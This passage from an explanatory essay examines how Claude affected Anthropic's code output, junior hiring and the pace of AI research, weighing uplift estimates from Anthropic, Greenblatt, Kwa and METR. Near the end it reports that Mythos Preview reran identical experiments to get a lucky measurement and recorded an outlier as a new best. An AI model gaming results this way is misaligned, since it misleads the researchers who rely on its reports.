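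That is reassuring about obvious faults, and the comparison is fairer than one between different engineers or different parts of the code. But people only delete bad code if they notice the problem. They have so much code to read and so little time to read it that some flaws may take longer than 90 days to surface. The checks also can't show whether the extra code was worth writing.

### Fewer junior hires

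The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, adds that the company tripled in size in a year while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. If these changes cover roughly the same period, the number of junior technical staff still grew by about 80%. It is less clear whether Anthropic hired fewer juniors. Their share of technical hires fell by two thirds, so their number fell unless total technical hiring at least tripled, and the researchers say only that it grew.

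AI is probably a large part of the reason the junior share fell. Around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI. The junior share barely changed outside the technical departments, and 华尔街见闻 reports that the number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. A fast-growing company can also attract experienced people who would once have turned it down, which would lower the junior share even without AI.

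Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Hiring managers also put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on technical specialties. Hochstein finds the trend unsurprising and depressing, because an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Fewer people will now get the chance to learn the hard way, as the senior engineer did.

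Existing staff did better than the gloomiest interviewees had feared. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a team that wrote short text for the company's website until AI took over the task in spring 2026, and then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than they had been in 2025. Anthropic has also set up an early warning system for jobs at risk. But so far the people who lose out are mostly those Anthropic doesn't hire, and Token Runner quotes the researchers as saying that, of the company's measures, "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

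### How far Anthropic's experience carries over

Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the sample as 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, surveyed in August 2026. On average, staff thought AI could do 75% of their working hours by 2030, compared with 28% among employed US adults.

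The two groups reason about jobs in much the same way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. They disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Staff's greater experience with the newest models is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but their work is also unusually well suited to AI. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

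Measured effects at other companies are smaller. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) estimates that, among tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026, those who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. This is not directly comparable with Anthropic's fivefold rise in commits, because one pull request can contain many commits and the fivefold figure includes every cause of growth. Even so, a company that adopts the same kind of tool would probably see smaller gains than Anthropic's.

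In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found one reason for this in data from 718 firms. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This resembles the shortage of human attention at Anthropic. It also fits Anthropic's finding that agents' code lasts as well as people's, since reviewers may catch the problems before the code is accepted.

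The hiring pattern seems to generalize better. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), by Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the interviewees, AI had led to slower hiring but not to many layoffs, and companies often got the most out of it when they redesigned people's jobs to suit it. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they probably use and like AI more than most employers do.

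Fortune (2026) reported in July that McCrory saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market, with unemployment at 4.2% in June. That is compatible with reduced hiring at companies like these, because people they don't hire may find work elsewhere.

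## What the study implies for automating AI research

Anthropic's engineers use Claude to build the next Claude, while most companies that use Claude Code make something other than AI. If Claude makes Anthropic's engineers faster, better models may arrive sooner and make them faster again. At the extreme, an AI system would design and develop its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The 2025 study shows what the people who train Claude were using it for, but it doesn't estimate whether AI progress had sped up.

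Anthropic labeled each Claude Code transcript from August with one main task so that it could compare teams. On the pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, 54.6% of use was for building new features, and much of this was running extra experiments. Some other teams used Claude Code for work further from model training. For example, 48.9% of the security team's use was for understanding code, mainly the security implications of different parts of it.

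The extra experiments fit the account of the researcher who set many copies of Claude to work on different approaches to one problem. Claude was evidently letting researchers try more ideas by August 2025. But Anthropic doesn't say how many experiments the pre-training team ran, or how many it learned anything from.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of a researcher's time and Claude makes it *k* times faster. The researcher still has to decide what to try, interpret the results and talk to colleagues. If all that takes as long as before, the same work now takes (1 − s) + s/k of the old time, and the overall speed-up is

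1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If coding takes half the time and becomes eight times faster, the work as a whole becomes about 1.8 times faster (1/0.5625). Even if coding took no time at all, the work would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The formula assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before, and that AI neither helps nor hinders the rest of their work. Time spent checking Claude's code would lower the result, and help with reading papers or analyzing data would raise it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post on recursive self-improvement, applied the same law to the company, which was producing so much code that human review had become a bottleneck.

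Experiments also need computing power. A researcher who works 1.8 times as fast can't run 1.8 times as many experiments on the same chips, so AI progress should speed up by less than the researchers do, though the main dispute is over how much less.

### Anthropic's fourfold uplift

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company's safety policy treats AI that doubles the pace of AI progress as a danger threshold, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of it. Technical staff had estimated their productivity with the model compared with using no AI, and Anthropic reported that "the geometric mean is on the order of 4×". But Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through such productivity gains "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe".

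Part of the argument was that promising ideas have to be tested at scale, which takes computing power. Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than first reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company's index of model capabilities was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend, but staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research. Anthropic kept the details confidential, so the public can't check that attribution.

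In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt doubted both numbers. He pointed out that "4×" could mean several things, and proposed a stricter measure, serial labor acceleration. This is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, in meetings as well as in coding, to get as much done without AI. He guessed, with low confidence, that it was about 1.55.

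Greenblatt then estimated how this measure affects the pace of AI progress. He models the speedup in algorithmic progress as L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is serial labor acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. He attributes about a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With no extra computing power, an L of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of AI progress takes an L of about 5.3. The fortyfold uplift implied by Anthropic's estimate would make AI progress more than five times as fast.

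The exponents are guesses, and they matter a lot. For a fortyfold uplift to only double progress, the exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25, just below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Greenblatt finds plausible. At 0.7, a true fourfold uplift would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. Greenblatt said that if he came to believe the fourfold figure, his median estimate for when coding in AI research will be automated would drop from four years away to about 1.3.

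If the 50% productivity gain that staff reported in 2025 were equivalent to a serial labor acceleration of 1.5, it would have made AI progress about 17% faster, using Greenblatt's main exponents. That is probably an overestimate, because the gain in value was probably below 50%.

The June post gives more detail about what appears to be the same survey. In March 2026, 130 members of research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview on projects they would have worked on regardless, and the median estimate was around 4×. The wording excludes optional extras such as dashboards, which improves on the 2025 survey but also makes the answer harder to believe. Faster coding alone could produce a fourfold gain on the same projects only if coding used to take at least three quarters of the time. Otherwise, Claude must also have sped up much of the other work. Anthropic itself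 expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also reported in June that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implied a large researcher uplift, which he defined in the same way as serial labor acceleration.

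Kwa argues that researchers must have changed their mix of coding and other work, unless the new code is padded or of little use. With a fixed mix, even infinitely fast coding would only have let them write twice as much code, because the other half of their work would have taken as long as before, but they wrote eight times as much. If the mix did change, the simple formula no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed one.

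His simplest model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economics formula for combining two inputs. The value of research is the amount of code raised to the power β, times the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is 0.5 and only code has grown, by eightfold, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This is higher than 1.8 because extra code can partly make up for other work. For example, a researcher might run ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

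Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Each row of the table shows what would have to be true for code output to have risen eightfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
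| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift in the last column barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people will want less of it, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding has become extremely fast and freed up a lot of time. If it is a good substitute, people spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same rise. The uplift is stable partly by luck, because 8 is close to the value at which these two effects cancel out.

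The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a β of one third gives an uplift of exactly 2, and a lower β gives a smaller uplift.

The models also treat every line of code as equally valuable. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for the central estimate of 1.83 lowers uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa thinks AI probably helps with more than code, which would raise uplift, and settles on a central estimate of about 2.5.

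Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had relied too much on one metric. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and the simplest model gives an uplift of only 1.6. A reader commented on Kwa's post that they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. If AI research works like that, the pre-training team's extra experiments could produce a lot of code but little progress.

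Kwa's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's claim that overall progress had not doubled, because Kwa was estimating the speed of researchers. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83 makes research progress 1.77 times faster. Kwa does disagree with Greenblatt about uplift itself. Newer data explains little of that disagreement, because code output was already 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026, which gives an uplift of 2.4 in the simplest model.

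### Whether progress has sped up

Later in 2026 METR measured the pace of progress more directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

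If both central estimates are right, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, close to what Greenblatt's formula gives for a serial labor acceleration of 4. Anthropic's figure of a fortyfold uplift to double the speed of progress now looks much too high. By that figure, staff would have needed a roughly twentyfold uplift by October to account for what METR found.

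But the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR also reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't see it.

### The work staff kept in 2025

In 2025 most staff would fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, and they kept for themselves the decisions that called for strategy or "taste". In research, taste covers choosing a problem, designing experiments and deciding what the results mean. AI has advanced faster on some of these than on others.

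AI has come furthest in designing experiments for a problem someone else has set. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated this from coding skill by having each model propose experiments that a second, fixed AI system then coded and ran. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model, had 40 hours on one specialized chip. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts recruited to work under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing time, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

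These results weaken the argument that limited computing power will hold back progress, because better-chosen experiments get more out of the same chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the yield of each hour of computing would speed up progress in algorithms by 37%, even if nobody worked faster. But real research rarely has such a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

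None of the 540 official submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The tasks may reward good combinations of known methods. In the June post, Anthropic argues that most AI progress is similar, in that researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

Models are worse at deciding which results to trust. The best human experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Anthropic's system card describes a more blatant case, in which Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimization task. In most of them, it reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one outlier as a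 new best.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem. Anthropic has some evidence on a smaller kind of choice, the next step in an investigation. It picked 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, and asked models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

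Longer tasks give a better idea of how much researchers can hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. As Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents would do on the work researchers kept.

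A 46% success rate also falls well short of full delegation in the 2025 survey's sense, because someone has to check which tasks the agent got right. AI can now sometimes design experiments when the goal is clear, but choosing the goal and judging when to believe a result are still mostly human work. METR's assessment is consistent with this. According to Globaia's summary of that assessment, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

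### What a lab would have to publish

Better surveys would help, but only if respondents know exactly what they are estimating. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of uplift than from an unbiased sample. He also wants senior figures at Anthropic to give their estimates.

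AI labs could test Kwa's argument with two kinds of internal data. A lab could publish how its researchers divided their time before and after they had coding agents, which would replace the guess about β and show which row of the table is most accurate. OpenAI's November report already has a section on how its researchers allocate their time. A lab could also have engineers rate a random sample of merged code, without knowing who or what wrote it, on whether it is longer than necessary and whether anyone would miss it. The ratings would show whether Kwa or Rush is closer on how much of the eightfold increase is real.

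To resolve the larger dispute, a lab would have to show how much progress depends on researchers and how much on computing power. Anthropic says it has estimates of this but has not published them. Those estimates are the reason its uplift figure is fortyfold while Greenblatt's is about fivefold. The relevant records are how much computing power each project used, how many people worked on it, and how much its results improved the next model. For each major improvement, the lab could also record whether a person or an AI system had the idea, and who tested it.

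Much of this is commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Greenblatt suggests letting outsiders review the company's model of progress in private. The reviewers could then publish the estimated effect of doubling researchers' speed, with its margin of error, without revealing the research behind it.
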